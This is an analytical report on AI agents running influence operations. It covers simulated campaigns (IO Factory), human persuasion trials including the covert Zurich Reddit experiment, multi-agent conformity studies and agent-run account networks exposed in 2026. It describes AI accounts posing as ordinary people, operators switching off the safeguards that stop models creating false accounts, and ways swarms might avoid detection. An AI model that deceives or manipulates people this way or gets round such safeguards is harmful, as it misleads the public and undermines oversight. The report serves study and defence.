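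The IO Factory simulation has three kinds of agent. *Civilians* are the audience. *Operators* run the campaign's public accounts. A single *manager* reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators private guidance, but never posts. The campaign moves through ten phases, including studying the population, designing narratives, producing content, amplifying it and adapting to the results. The main runs used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model with less than half as many parameters as the one in the USC experiment.

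In a campaign to lower trust in public institutions, a message travels as follows:

1. **Action.** An operator sees a limited part of the platform, such as recent posts from accounts it follows. The model picks one permitted action, and a second call to the model writes the text. The software checks that the action is allowed in the current phase, then publishes the post.
2. **Visibility.** The post can appear in a civilian's feed if the civilian follows the operator, or through search, trends or recommendations. Many posts may never reach a given civilian.
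3. **Exposure.** If a civilian encounters the post and the encounter meets the study's criteria, the software records an exposure.
4. **Judge reading.** A language model acting as judge rates the post. It assesses whether the post is relevant to trust in institutions, which way it points, how persuasive it is and how confident the judge is in its reading.
5. **Belief update.** A fixed formula turns the ratings into a change in that civilian's trust, which is a number from 0 to 10.

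The formula multiplies seven quantities:

change = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

- *p* is how persuasive the judge found the post.
- *τ* is the civilian's trust in the account that posted it.
- *u* is a weight for how readily this civilian's beliefs change.
- *r* is a weight for repetition, which shrinks each time the civilian sees the same post again, down to a set minimum.
- *λ* is the general rate at which this belief can change.
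- *d* is the direction in which the post pushes.
- *γ* is the judge's confidence.

Suppose a civilian starts with a trust score of 6 and sees a post attacking a health ministry. With invented values of 0.5 for persuasiveness, 0.4 for trust in the source, 1 for the civilian's weight, 1 for repetition, 0.1 for the general rate, −1 for direction and 0.8 for confidence, the civilian's trust falls by 0.016 to 5.984. If the repetition weight halves on a second viewing, the same post lowers trust by another 0.008.

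The formula multiplies these quantities, so if any of them is zero, there is no effect. For example, a persuasive post does nothing if the civilian doesn't trust the account at all. The formula also makes the researchers' assumptions easier to inspect than if a language model decided, in some unexplained way, how much a person would change.

### Directional lift

Civilians also influence one another, so their beliefs would drift even without a campaign. Olejnik and colleagues therefore paired every run that contained a campaign with a baseline run. The baseline had the same civilians, platform and update formula but no operators or manager. *Directional lift* is the movement in the campaign run minus the movement in the baseline run, with the sign arranged so that a positive number means success for the campaign:

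lift = *q* × [(campaign end − campaign start) − (baseline end − baseline start)]

Each term in brackets is the civilians' average score. The sign *q* is 1 if the campaign's goal is to raise the score and −1 if the goal is to lower it. For a hypothetical campaign to reduce trust, if average trust fell by 0.5 with the campaign and by 0.2 without it, the lift would be 0.3.

The main tests had 10,000 civilians, and the campaign runs also had 1,000 operators. One campaign tried to make civilians trust Russia more and to make them keener on eating insects. The second tried to reduce trust in public institutions. Each campaign had 13 matched pairs of runs.

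| Target | Directional lift, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Exposures judged per run | Exposures that changed a belief | Civilians' posts on the topic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | about 495,000 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | about 495,000 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | about 597,000 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three results were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), which means that the simulator produced the shift reliably across reruns. Rerunning the simulator can't show that people would react in the same way.

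The shifts were small, between about 1% and 3% of the scale, in a population where one account in eleven belonged to the campaign. About half of the civilians had a recorded interaction involving an operator. The institutions campaign lowered civilians' average trust and also widened the spread of their beliefs, which was about 22% greater than in the baseline.

The two campaigns differed in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that trust is easier to destroy than to build. The institutions campaign had one target instead of two, and a much larger share of the exposures changed the belief in question. Olejnik and colleagues therefore interpret the campaigns separately.

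The results for Russia and insects show that more talk about a topic doesn't always mean a larger change in belief. Civilians wrote about Russia nearly three times as often as about insects, yet the two lifts in belief were almost equal. Someone who judged the campaign only by how much civilians wrote would have thought it much more successful on Russia. But the researchers didn't count topics in the baseline runs, so some of the talk might have happened anyway.

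As in the USC experiment, the operators did little to hide their coordination. They scored 1.000 for coordinated posting in every run of both campaigns. That appears to be the maximum score, and if so, it can't show whether one campaign was more coordinated than the other.

A further run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, is included only to show that the software works at that size. The paper's evidence about beliefs comes from the smaller runs.

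The paper names the model and the hardware, Nvidia's H200 chips, but does not report how much money or computing time the simulation used. Those figures would be hard to apply to a real campaign because much of the computing goes to simulating 10,000 civilians and judging half a million exposures, which a real operator would not have to pay for. But a real operator would have to obtain accounts, which the simulator provides for free, and keep them from being suspended.

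### What the simulation assumes

IO Factory's formula largely determines the direction of the result. As long as trust in a source can't be negative, a post that attacks public institutions can lower a civilian's trust in them or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A real reader who dislikes the source might trust the institutions more after reading the post. If 1,000 accounts push in one direction and nobody can react against them, the average will almost certainly shift that way. The size of the shift is more informative, but it depends on *λ*, which the researchers choose.

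A second difficulty is that the same model, Gemma, wrote the campaign's posts, chose the civilians' actions and judged how persuasive the posts were. It may well give higher ratings to the kind of arguments it would make itself. Olejnik and colleagues keep the judge's settings the same in the campaign and baseline runs, which makes the comparison fair within the simulation, but they acknowledge that this does not validate the judge against anything outside it.

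The manager in IO Factory also has information that no real operator could get. Its summaries include how far the civilians' beliefs have moved, and the first phase of the campaign produces an overview of which beliefs they hold and how susceptible they are. A real swarm would have to infer this from likes and replies.

The simulations also have little competition for attention. In the USC experiment, an agent could receive up to 100 recommended posts per step on a platform with only 49 other accounts, so it could probably see most of what they wrote. In the feeds that Eady and colleagues studied in 2016, posts from national news media far outnumbered the Russian ones. Neither simulation includes nearly that much professional news.

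Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) measured belief differently, by questioning the simulated users. For *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, they built a network of 1,000 agents at the University of Murcia. Fixed probabilities decided when the ordinary accounts acted, and a language model wrote their posts. To question an agent, the researchers gave the model the agent's profile and everything the agent had read, then asked five questions about the campaign's claim.

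This means a campaign can fail. Without any campaign, agreement with a new narrative about immigration declined over time. Small campaigns mostly just slowed the decline, while large ones increased agreement. The narrative reached more than 80% of ordinary accounts only when operators controlled 30% of the network, an unrealistically high share for any large platform.

Asking the model about an agent's beliefs has its own weaknesses. The answers are only the model's guess at how a person with a certain age, job and personality would respond. The team's main score for belief change may also miss some changes, because the team rescales each agent's five answers before comparing them, apparently so that they add up to one. If so, the score would show no change for an agent whose answers all rose from 0.2 to 0.8, although the team's separate charts of average belief would show it.

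Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, found that language-model agents, like humans, tend to connect with similar agents and influence one another, but that the structure of their toxic posting differed from that of humans. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction among language models can magnify their biases, create new ones or reverse individual preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to group size. A result from 50 or 10,000 agents may therefore not hold for a million, even if they are all language models.

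### What the researchers claim

Both teams are more careful in their papers than in public. Orlando and colleagues write that their results are comparisons between conditions, not direct estimates of real-world impact. In the university's announcement, Luceri says that automated campaigns are "already technically possible", though Ballon adds that he is careful to note the study was only a simulation.

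The gap between results and claims is wider for IO Factory. Its results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness", according to the paper. But in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, Olejnik writes that the team has demonstrated that AI systems can now operate the whole information campaign. He also says that IO Factory can pursue any change in a population that can be represented and measured.

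The claim about autonomy is partly right. People set the targets, the order of the phases and the permitted actions, but the manager and operator agents then ran the campaign without anyone approving each step. This is close to the top of the ladder of autonomy, and it is good evidence that an open-weight model can plan, post and revise a campaign for a long time. But "the whole campaign" is an overstatement, because the agents did not have to handle some of the hardest parts. The platform gave them accounts, never suspended them and told them what their audience believed.

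The claim about pursuing any measurable change is much weaker, because a belief in the simulator is a number that the software can read and the formula can change. Operators have always found it difficult to measure and change the beliefs of real people.

### What validation would need

Olejnik and colleagues want future studies to check the judge's ratings against those of human readers, to vary the models and settings, and to compare the simulator's output with real observations where that is ethical. Orlando and colleagues plan to use data from verified influence operations. Both proposals are sensible, but neither team says what result would count as a failure.

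The 2016 Russian campaign would be a good test for a simulator, because Eady and colleagues measured both people's exposure to it and their attitudes. They found a shift in attitudes close to zero, so a simulator given the same pattern of exposure should show the same. If it showed a large shift, its update rate would probably be too high.

Passing that test wouldn't be enough, since setting the update rate to zero also produces a shift of zero. The simulator should also reproduce a case of a campaign with a measurable effect, such as the share of talk about President Zelenskyy that the Clemson researchers traced to invented stories. A simulator that got both results right with the same settings would deserve some trust, particularly if its developers fixed those settings beforehand. Experiments on real people could supply a starting value for how much a single message or conversation changes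 someone's mind.

A better control would also help. IO Factory's baseline has no operators, so the lift combines the effect of the campaign's message with the effect of adding 1,000 active accounts to the platform. Researchers could instead keep the operators and have them post about an unrelated topic, such as gardening. If trust in public institutions still fell, the campaign's arguments could not be the whole explanation.

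## What experiments on people show about AI persuasion

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers used accounts that posted replies written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and they award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers counted the deltas that the AI-written replies received.

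Other teams have run much larger trials on paid volunteers. These trials measure the effect better, but in a less natural setting. A few small experiments have also tested whether several AI agents that agree are more persuasive than one, which is the most relevant question for judging swarms.

### The Zurich experiment

The Zurich team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), carried no authors' names. It describes three kinds of AI reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random:

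- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's earlier posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** the researchers had trained the model on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post the software produced 16 possible replies and a model picked the best. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

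| Source of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The personalised replies did better than about 99% of the forum's regular commenters. Personalisation added little, since the generic replies did almost as well. According to the draft, nobody on the forum said they suspected that an AI had written the comments.

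Some accounts also used invented life stories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the personas. The rape victim persona played down the trauma of his assault, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The accounts posted 1,783 comments in all, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

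### Problems with the comparison

The main result, that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, depends on a weak comparison. The human figure covers ordinary users' direct replies to posts, many of which were presumably hasty, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The AI accounts also skipped posts that depended on recent events, which human commenters could answer. The researchers did check that the AI's advantage wasn't due only to replying sooner.

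The experiment had no proper control group. The researchers could have left a random selection of suitable posts alone and compared how many posters changed their minds in each group. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of the posters who gave the AI a delta would have changed their minds anyway, perhaps because a human later made the same point.

The researchers also dropped every post that later disappeared, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on. If people who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their posts, the reported rates are too high. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, and the three groups were about equal in size, the overall AI rate would fall from 14.6% to 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human figure, so the AI replies probably had an advantage, though perhaps a much smaller one than the draft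 suggests.

People who have asked for arguments give a delta to acknowledge a good one publicly. It doesn't show that they still held the new view a week later. The invented life stories also make the result harder to interpret, because a reader may defer to someone who claims to be a rape survivor on the subject of rape, regardless of the argument's quality. The software chose only one reply to each post, so the experiment can't show what happens when several accounts agree.

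Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, showed that an experiment on Reddit can include a control group. They gave users small awards for posts and comments on uncontroversial topics, from either a clearly labelled bot or an apparently human account, and gave nothing to a randomly chosen group. Across 2,442 cases, the awards did not make people more active. Awards that the bot said it had given by lottery seemed to make people less active, but that result is shaky because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them. An award is also a much weaker form of influence than an argument.

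### Consent and publication

The Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on users believing they are talking to people.

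The researchers' argument is partly convincing, because people who know that an AI is trying to persuade them may react differently. But it doesn't explain why the researchers didn't consult the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. The moderators might well have refused, but that is a poor reason for not asking them.

The university had approved the study. After the moderators complained, its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but the university declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit then made formal legal demands against the researchers, who voluntarily decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The result therefore rests on a short draft that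 never went through normal scientific review.

### Trials with volunteers

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion around the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). They randomly assigned each participant to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. More than 2,300 Americans took part about two months before their election. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according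 to Nature Asia, so a disguised account might be more or less persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined what makes a model persuasive by testing 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. These are relative gains, so a model that shifted opinion by 8 points would shift it by about 12 after a 51% gain. Personalisation mattered less, in line with the small difference in Zurich.

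Model size had a modest effect. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 percentage points of persuasion. On that trend, a model with a hundredth of the computing power would be only about 3 points less persuasive. An operator using a small open-weight model may therefore lose fairly little persuasiveness.

The newest trial, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the average shift in agreement compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

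| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated their views a second time. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), so most of the change had disappeared, but some had lasted for months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

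### Persuasiveness, accuracy and length

In the 2025 *Science* study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The persuasive models supplied the most information, including the most misinformation.

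The 2026 results fit this explanation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive each type of persuader was than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

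Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) then limited the AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters had done. With these limits, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than the coached debaters.

This weakens the argument that swarms will exploit AI's superhuman persuasiveness. An account that wants to pass for an ordinary person has to write short comments at a believable pace, so it loses most of its advantage over a skilled human. It would still cost little to run and be as persuasive as a world-class debater writing at the same length. A swarm might also make up for the lost volume by dividing its 37 claims among a dozen accounts. Whether this works depends on how readers respond to a group that agrees.

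### Do several agents persuade more than one?

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested most directly whether the number of AI agents affects how persuasive they are. They had people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, and analysed the results for 93 participants. The arguments were the same whether one agent presented them all or several took turns.

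When the agents disagreed with the participant, a group of three shifted opinion 0.51 points towards their side on a scale from 1 to 6, while a single agent shifted it 0.16 points away from its own. Five agents did not do significantly better than one, perhaps because people resisted the more obvious pressure. Participants felt more pressure to agree with a group than with a single agent, and one person in the five-agent group compared the experience to a high-school clique. But participants didn't find a group's arguments more convincing.

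The gap of 0.67 points between one agent and three is probably an overestimate. It amounts to 13% of the scale, about the same as the full effect of an AI conversation in the 2026 trial, and it comes from groups of about 30 people. The single agent's failure to persuade is also odd, because single chatbots reliably persuade people in larger studies. Moreover, a host agent guided the discussion, which doesn't usually happen on social media, and some participants said it had pointed out that the others all agreed.

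In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people in a group chat with three agents. In one condition all three agents opposed the participant, and in another, one opposed and two supported. On factual statements, such as whether koalas are bears, participants' opinions moved further when all three agents opposed them. On questions of value, such as whether customers must always tip, the number of opponents made no difference.

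For the result on facts, the researchers measured how far each participant moved regardless of direction, so someone who became more stubborn counted as much as someone who gave in. When they took direction into account, the conditions did not reliably differ. Some participants found the unanimity suspicious, and one said it "looked coordinated or scripted". Lee and Lee report in a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), that people who inferred coordinated pressure often held their original view more firmly. A swarm whose accounts agree too closely could therefore strengthen opposition.

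However, unanimous AI advice can lead people into mistakes. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from AI systems that were right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. People relied too much on advisers who agreed with each other, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. One real person who speaks up in a thread might therefore weaken a swarm's false majority.

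In all these experiments, people knew they were dealing with AI. They may have discounted the agents' agreement because they assumed the agents were copies of one system. Readers of a swarm's posts wouldn't know to discount such agreement, so its accounts might gain credibility from agreeing with one another, even though Song and colleagues' agents did not.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation by not telling people which of their partners were AI. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired participants described the same abstract shape, and the group gradually settled on a shared description. When agents made up an eighth of the group, people's descriptions still had more influence. Once agents made up a third, people moved towards the agents' descriptions significantly more than the agents moved towards people's.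 The agents had an advantage because their initial wording was similar to each other's and they changed it less.

An operator could supply a third of the commenters in a single thread, though perhaps not on a whole platform. But people have little at stake when they describe a shape in a game, so they might copy a stranger's wording there without adopting the stranger's view of immigration.

An operator could also stage an argument between accounts for people to watch. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one earlier experiment found that watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. Evidence on whether people conform to groups of robots is mixed. In one study, children conformed while adults tended to resist.

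Together, the experiments make it plausible that several agreeing agents have some extra effect, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of its size. None compared one disguised account with several disguised accounts making the same political arguments.

### From one reader to a population

Participants in the big trials were paid to read and answer for several minutes. Someone scrolling through a feed may give a comment two seconds, or none. A rough formula shows how much this matters:

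population shift = *e* × *r* × *a*

Here *e* is the average effect on a person who pays attention, *r* is the share of the population that the campaign reaches, and *a* is the share of the people reached who pay attention. The examples below take *e* from the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again in 2026 and use invented values for *r* and *a*.

| Illustration | *e* | *r* | *a* | Average shift |
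|---|---|---|---|---|
| National campaign, immediately | 12.9 points | 10% | 5% | 0.06 points |
| National campaign, months later | 1.9 points | 10% | 5% | 0.01 points |
| Small local forum, immediately | 12.9 points | 80% | 30% | 3.1 points |
| Small local forum, months later | 1.9 points | 80% | 30% | 0.5 points |

These figures are high estimates of the swarm's effect, because they assume that a comment persuades as much as a 14-minute conversation. They are also points on a scale of agreement, which don't convert directly into votes. Even at these high estimates, the national effect is tiny, though the local effect could matter if, for instance, the forum's members were about to vote on a planned dam.

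The formula also suggests that an operator would gain more from reaching more people than from making an already expert-level model more persuasive. Improving such a model might raise *e* by a few tenths, whereas a popular post can reach a hundred times as many people as an ordinary one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) similarly note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that readers repeat a claim to friends or that a rival campaign cancels its effect. It also assumes the swarm reaches each person only once, although its lasting accounts could return to the same readers every few weeks. Repeated contact might make up for the steep decline that the researchers measured after a single conversation, or it might annoy people.

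## Agent-run account networks exposed in 2026

In the operation Anthropic described in 2025, Claude chose which posts to like or answer, but a person had created the personas and dealt with the clients. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *New York Times*, 18 September 2026) described campaigns by Iran, China and two Israeli companies in which AI agents did much more of the work, opening false accounts, filling them with posts and coordinating their messages. The agents ran on Chinese open-weight models.

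Most of the details come from US officials, who spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss the matter, and from security researchers who knew of the campaigns. Two outside experts spoke under their own names, but only about the technology in general, so neither confirms what happened in these campaigns. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that open models allow a new level of autonomy, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a syndicated version of the article. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University expects agent-led campaigns to become more common, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The case of the Israeli company IntelEye is the best supported, because its co-founder and Meta both commented on it publicly.

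### What the officials say the agents did

The officials said this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then quickly posted false material about politics and current events. In most of the campaigns, the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating a false account.

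"Every stage" here covers everything from opening the accounts to coordinating their posts. It doesn't seem to include choosing the target country, audience or political line, which people presumably did. The officials also called the campaigns crude.

**Iran.** The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities. They tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026, and nearly 80,000 people followed them. Tagging journalists is an easy way to try to get a message into the mainstream press. Coverage there would be Category Four on the Breakout Scale, but the number of followers isn't evidence of whether the accounts got any.

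**China.** Officials said the Chinese campaign experimented with the same basic approach, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the investigation. The number of accounts, their targets and their messages aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how serious the campaign was.

Meta may have found part of the Iranian campaign three weeks before the *Times* article appeared. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported on 27 August that Meta had removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran. These accounts also posed as everyday Americans and shared anti-Republican memes. But Meta said only that the operators had used AI to create some of the content, and Axios reported that the accounts had "thousands" of followers.

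The two descriptions could still refer to the same campaign, since it might have had more followers on other platforms, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell. If it was the same campaign, either Meta and the officials disagree about how much the AI did, or Meta could see what the accounts posted but not what was running them.

Some later coverage made stronger claims than the officials, who spoke of "minimal human interaction". אדלסון (2026), in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד: "צבא הבוטים" של איראן* on the Israeli news site ynet, called the campaigns fully autonomous and said that they no longer needed a human operator in the background. The *Times* headline had already moved partly toward that claim by using the word "autonomous".

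Operators still use hosted models, even though the developers can cut them off. DiResta notes that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude, and Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI shut down a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT.

### IntelEye: a campaign or an experiment

IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of NSO Group, a spyware maker that the United States has blacklisted. A US security official told the *Times* that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts replied to posts about Israel's national elections, which were due the following month, and published material for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

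IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, replied that the company "does not operate influence campaigns". He said it had used DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, for defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. By his account, IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to autonomous agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, without much success. He accepted that the company should have told the platforms about the test. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts.

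Both sides agree that agents ran many false accounts on real platforms during an election campaign. They disagree about the purpose and where the accounts came from. The difference in numbers may matter less, since the official could have counted accounts that IntelEye had bought but couldn't use.

The political content doesn't reveal the purpose. Posts for and against Netanyahu fit Sellek's explanation, because a company testing a system has no reason to favour one side. They would also fit an operator who wanted to inflame an argument, as the Internet Research Agency did with its two opposing rallies in Houston. A company would need a demonstration whether it hoped to sell influence or protection.

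IntelEye gave the platforms no advance notice, though doing so would have been good evidence of defensive intent. Even if Sellek's account is fully accurate, the company sent agents into a debate among real voters without their consent. The Zurich researchers did the same to Reddit users, but they had their university's approval and used a forum where people had at least asked for arguments.

If IntelEye bought its accounts, its agents did not handle every stage, and they skipped one of the hardest. If nine accounts in ten don't work, as Sellek's figures suggest, each working account costs ten times the list price. He didn't say whether the other 9,000 never worked or whether the platforms suspended them later. He also had an interest in making the project sound small and harmless, so his report of little success calls for some caution.

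### Meta's Israeli network

Another Israeli operation used AI more narrowly. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes a network of 215 Facebook accounts, four Facebook Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, and 32,500 followed at least one of the Pages. The operators spent about $100 on advertising.

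They called their method "Mother-Child". The main accounts posed as local news outlets, civic groups, religious organisations or activists. Clusters of automated accounts then commented on the main accounts' posts with AI-written text tailored to each post. Platforms often promote posts that attract comments, so this helped the main accounts reach real users. The comments would also have looked to visitors like interest from a local audience, which is a simple form of synthetic consensus.

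Meta thinks the network worked for several paying clients. The network criticised candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, spread partisan material in Togo and Gabon, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and ran anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. A small cluster of bots commented on the New York mayoral campaign.

This network is probably separate from IntelEye, although both were Israeli and had roughly 1,000 accounts in use. IntelEye's agents commented on the Israeli elections, but Israel is not on Meta's list of targets. The report mainly covers the first half of 2026, whereas IntelEye's campaign took place over the summer. IntelEye's accounts were also spread over four platforms, so the similar totals are probably a coincidence.

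The Israeli firm BlackCore is a better match. In June the French government's disinformation agency, Viginum, said it suspected BlackCore of interfering in France's local elections in March and in elections in New York City and Scotland. It also suspected the firm of operating in Angola and Togo, according to Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026). All of these places fall within Meta's list. But two influence firms could have customers in the same countries, and neither Meta nor the syndicated *Times* article names the company involved. BlackCore may therefore be behind Meta's network, the second campaign in the *Times*, both or neither.

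### X's 200,000 accounts and the GoLaxy documents

The largest network exposed in 2026 was a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, which X announced in August. We learn the least about agents from this network. Simple scripts can run that many accounts, so its size isn't evidence of autonomy.

Many accounts in a large network may be inactive. Meta found about 575,000 accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta thinks the producers were storing them for later use, because an account with some history looks less suspicious than a new one. It is unclear whether the bot farm on X also contained stored accounts, but treating every false account as an active propagandist will overestimate the threat.

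Internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy leaked in 2025, but no accounts have been linked to it. The documents can show what the company wanted to build or sell. To show that it had deployed a swarm, investigators would have to trace active accounts to it and find out how much of their activity the software controlled.

At least one Chinese network that investigators caught in 2025 was far less advanced. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that the research firm Graphika found 11 fake news sites with 16 matching social media accounts. The accounts followed the posting schedule of CGTN English, a Chinese state broadcaster, almost to the minute, which is the kind of repetition a swarm would avoid. Investigators are more likely to catch an operation that makes this mistake, so the networks they expose are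 probably cruder than average.

### The November midterms

Some officials who spoke to the *Times* worried that agent-run campaigns would target American voters before the midterm elections in November. Foreign operations did target the elections, but there is little evidence that they used agents.

A week before the vote, the research firm Alethea reported that Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation that imitates news outlets, was interfering in elections in the United States, Israel and France. The operation had used more than 1,000 false accounts and spread about 150,000 posts in three days, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Alethea* (2026). That comes to at most 50 posts per account per day. An operation could reach these numbers without AI agents, and the pace suggests an attempt to flood the platform rather than to pass for ordinary people.

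Other cases don't match the fear any better. The Iranian accounts that attacked Republicans were active in the first half of the year, well before most voters were paying attention to the midterms. The false video about James Talarico in Texas was probably AI-generated, but a single video can be made without a swarm. A network that Meta traced to ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, did target Americans. It planted favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, while surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively.

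None of these reports shows that agents ran accounts aimed at the midterms. It is too early to conclude that nobody tried, because platforms often publish their findings months after an operation. If Meta followed the schedule of its August report, it would publish its findings for the autumn in early 2027.

### Where the networks stand on the ladder of autonomy

The placements below depend on public descriptions, which rarely include the instructions that the operators gave to their software.

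| Network | Who decided what the accounts did | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian campaign in the *Times* | Agents opened accounts, posted and coordinated, according to unnamed officials | Probably supervised agents |
| Chinese campaign in the *Times* | The same approach, with few details | Possibly supervised agents |
| IntelEye | Agents controlled accounts that the company says it bought | Supervised agents |
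| Meta's Iranian network aimed at Americans | Operators used AI for some of the content | Human operator with AI text |
| Meta's Israeli network | Software posted AI-written comments under chosen accounts | Human operator with AI text |
| Doppelganger before the midterms | Unclear, but the behaviour needs no agents | Scripted bot or human operator with AI text |
| X's bot farm | Unknown | Cannot be placed |
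| GoLaxy | The documents concern the company's systems rather than active accounts | Cannot be placed |

If the officials are right that agents coordinated the messaging by themselves, the Iranian campaign had at least one feature of the top step, unsupervised agents. It would belong there only if the agents also revised their intermediate aims and kept the campaign going without help.

It is also unclear whether any of these networks was a swarm. The Iranian campaign appears to have had several agents, lasting identities and coordination, but the public descriptions don't establish the adaptation and shared allocation of tasks that Schroeder and colleagues' October definition also requires. Replying to a stranger's post isn't enough to show adaptation, because a plain chatbot can do that. Better evidence would be a record of the agents dropping a topic that got no response, or moving accounts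 from one community to another, without a person telling them to.

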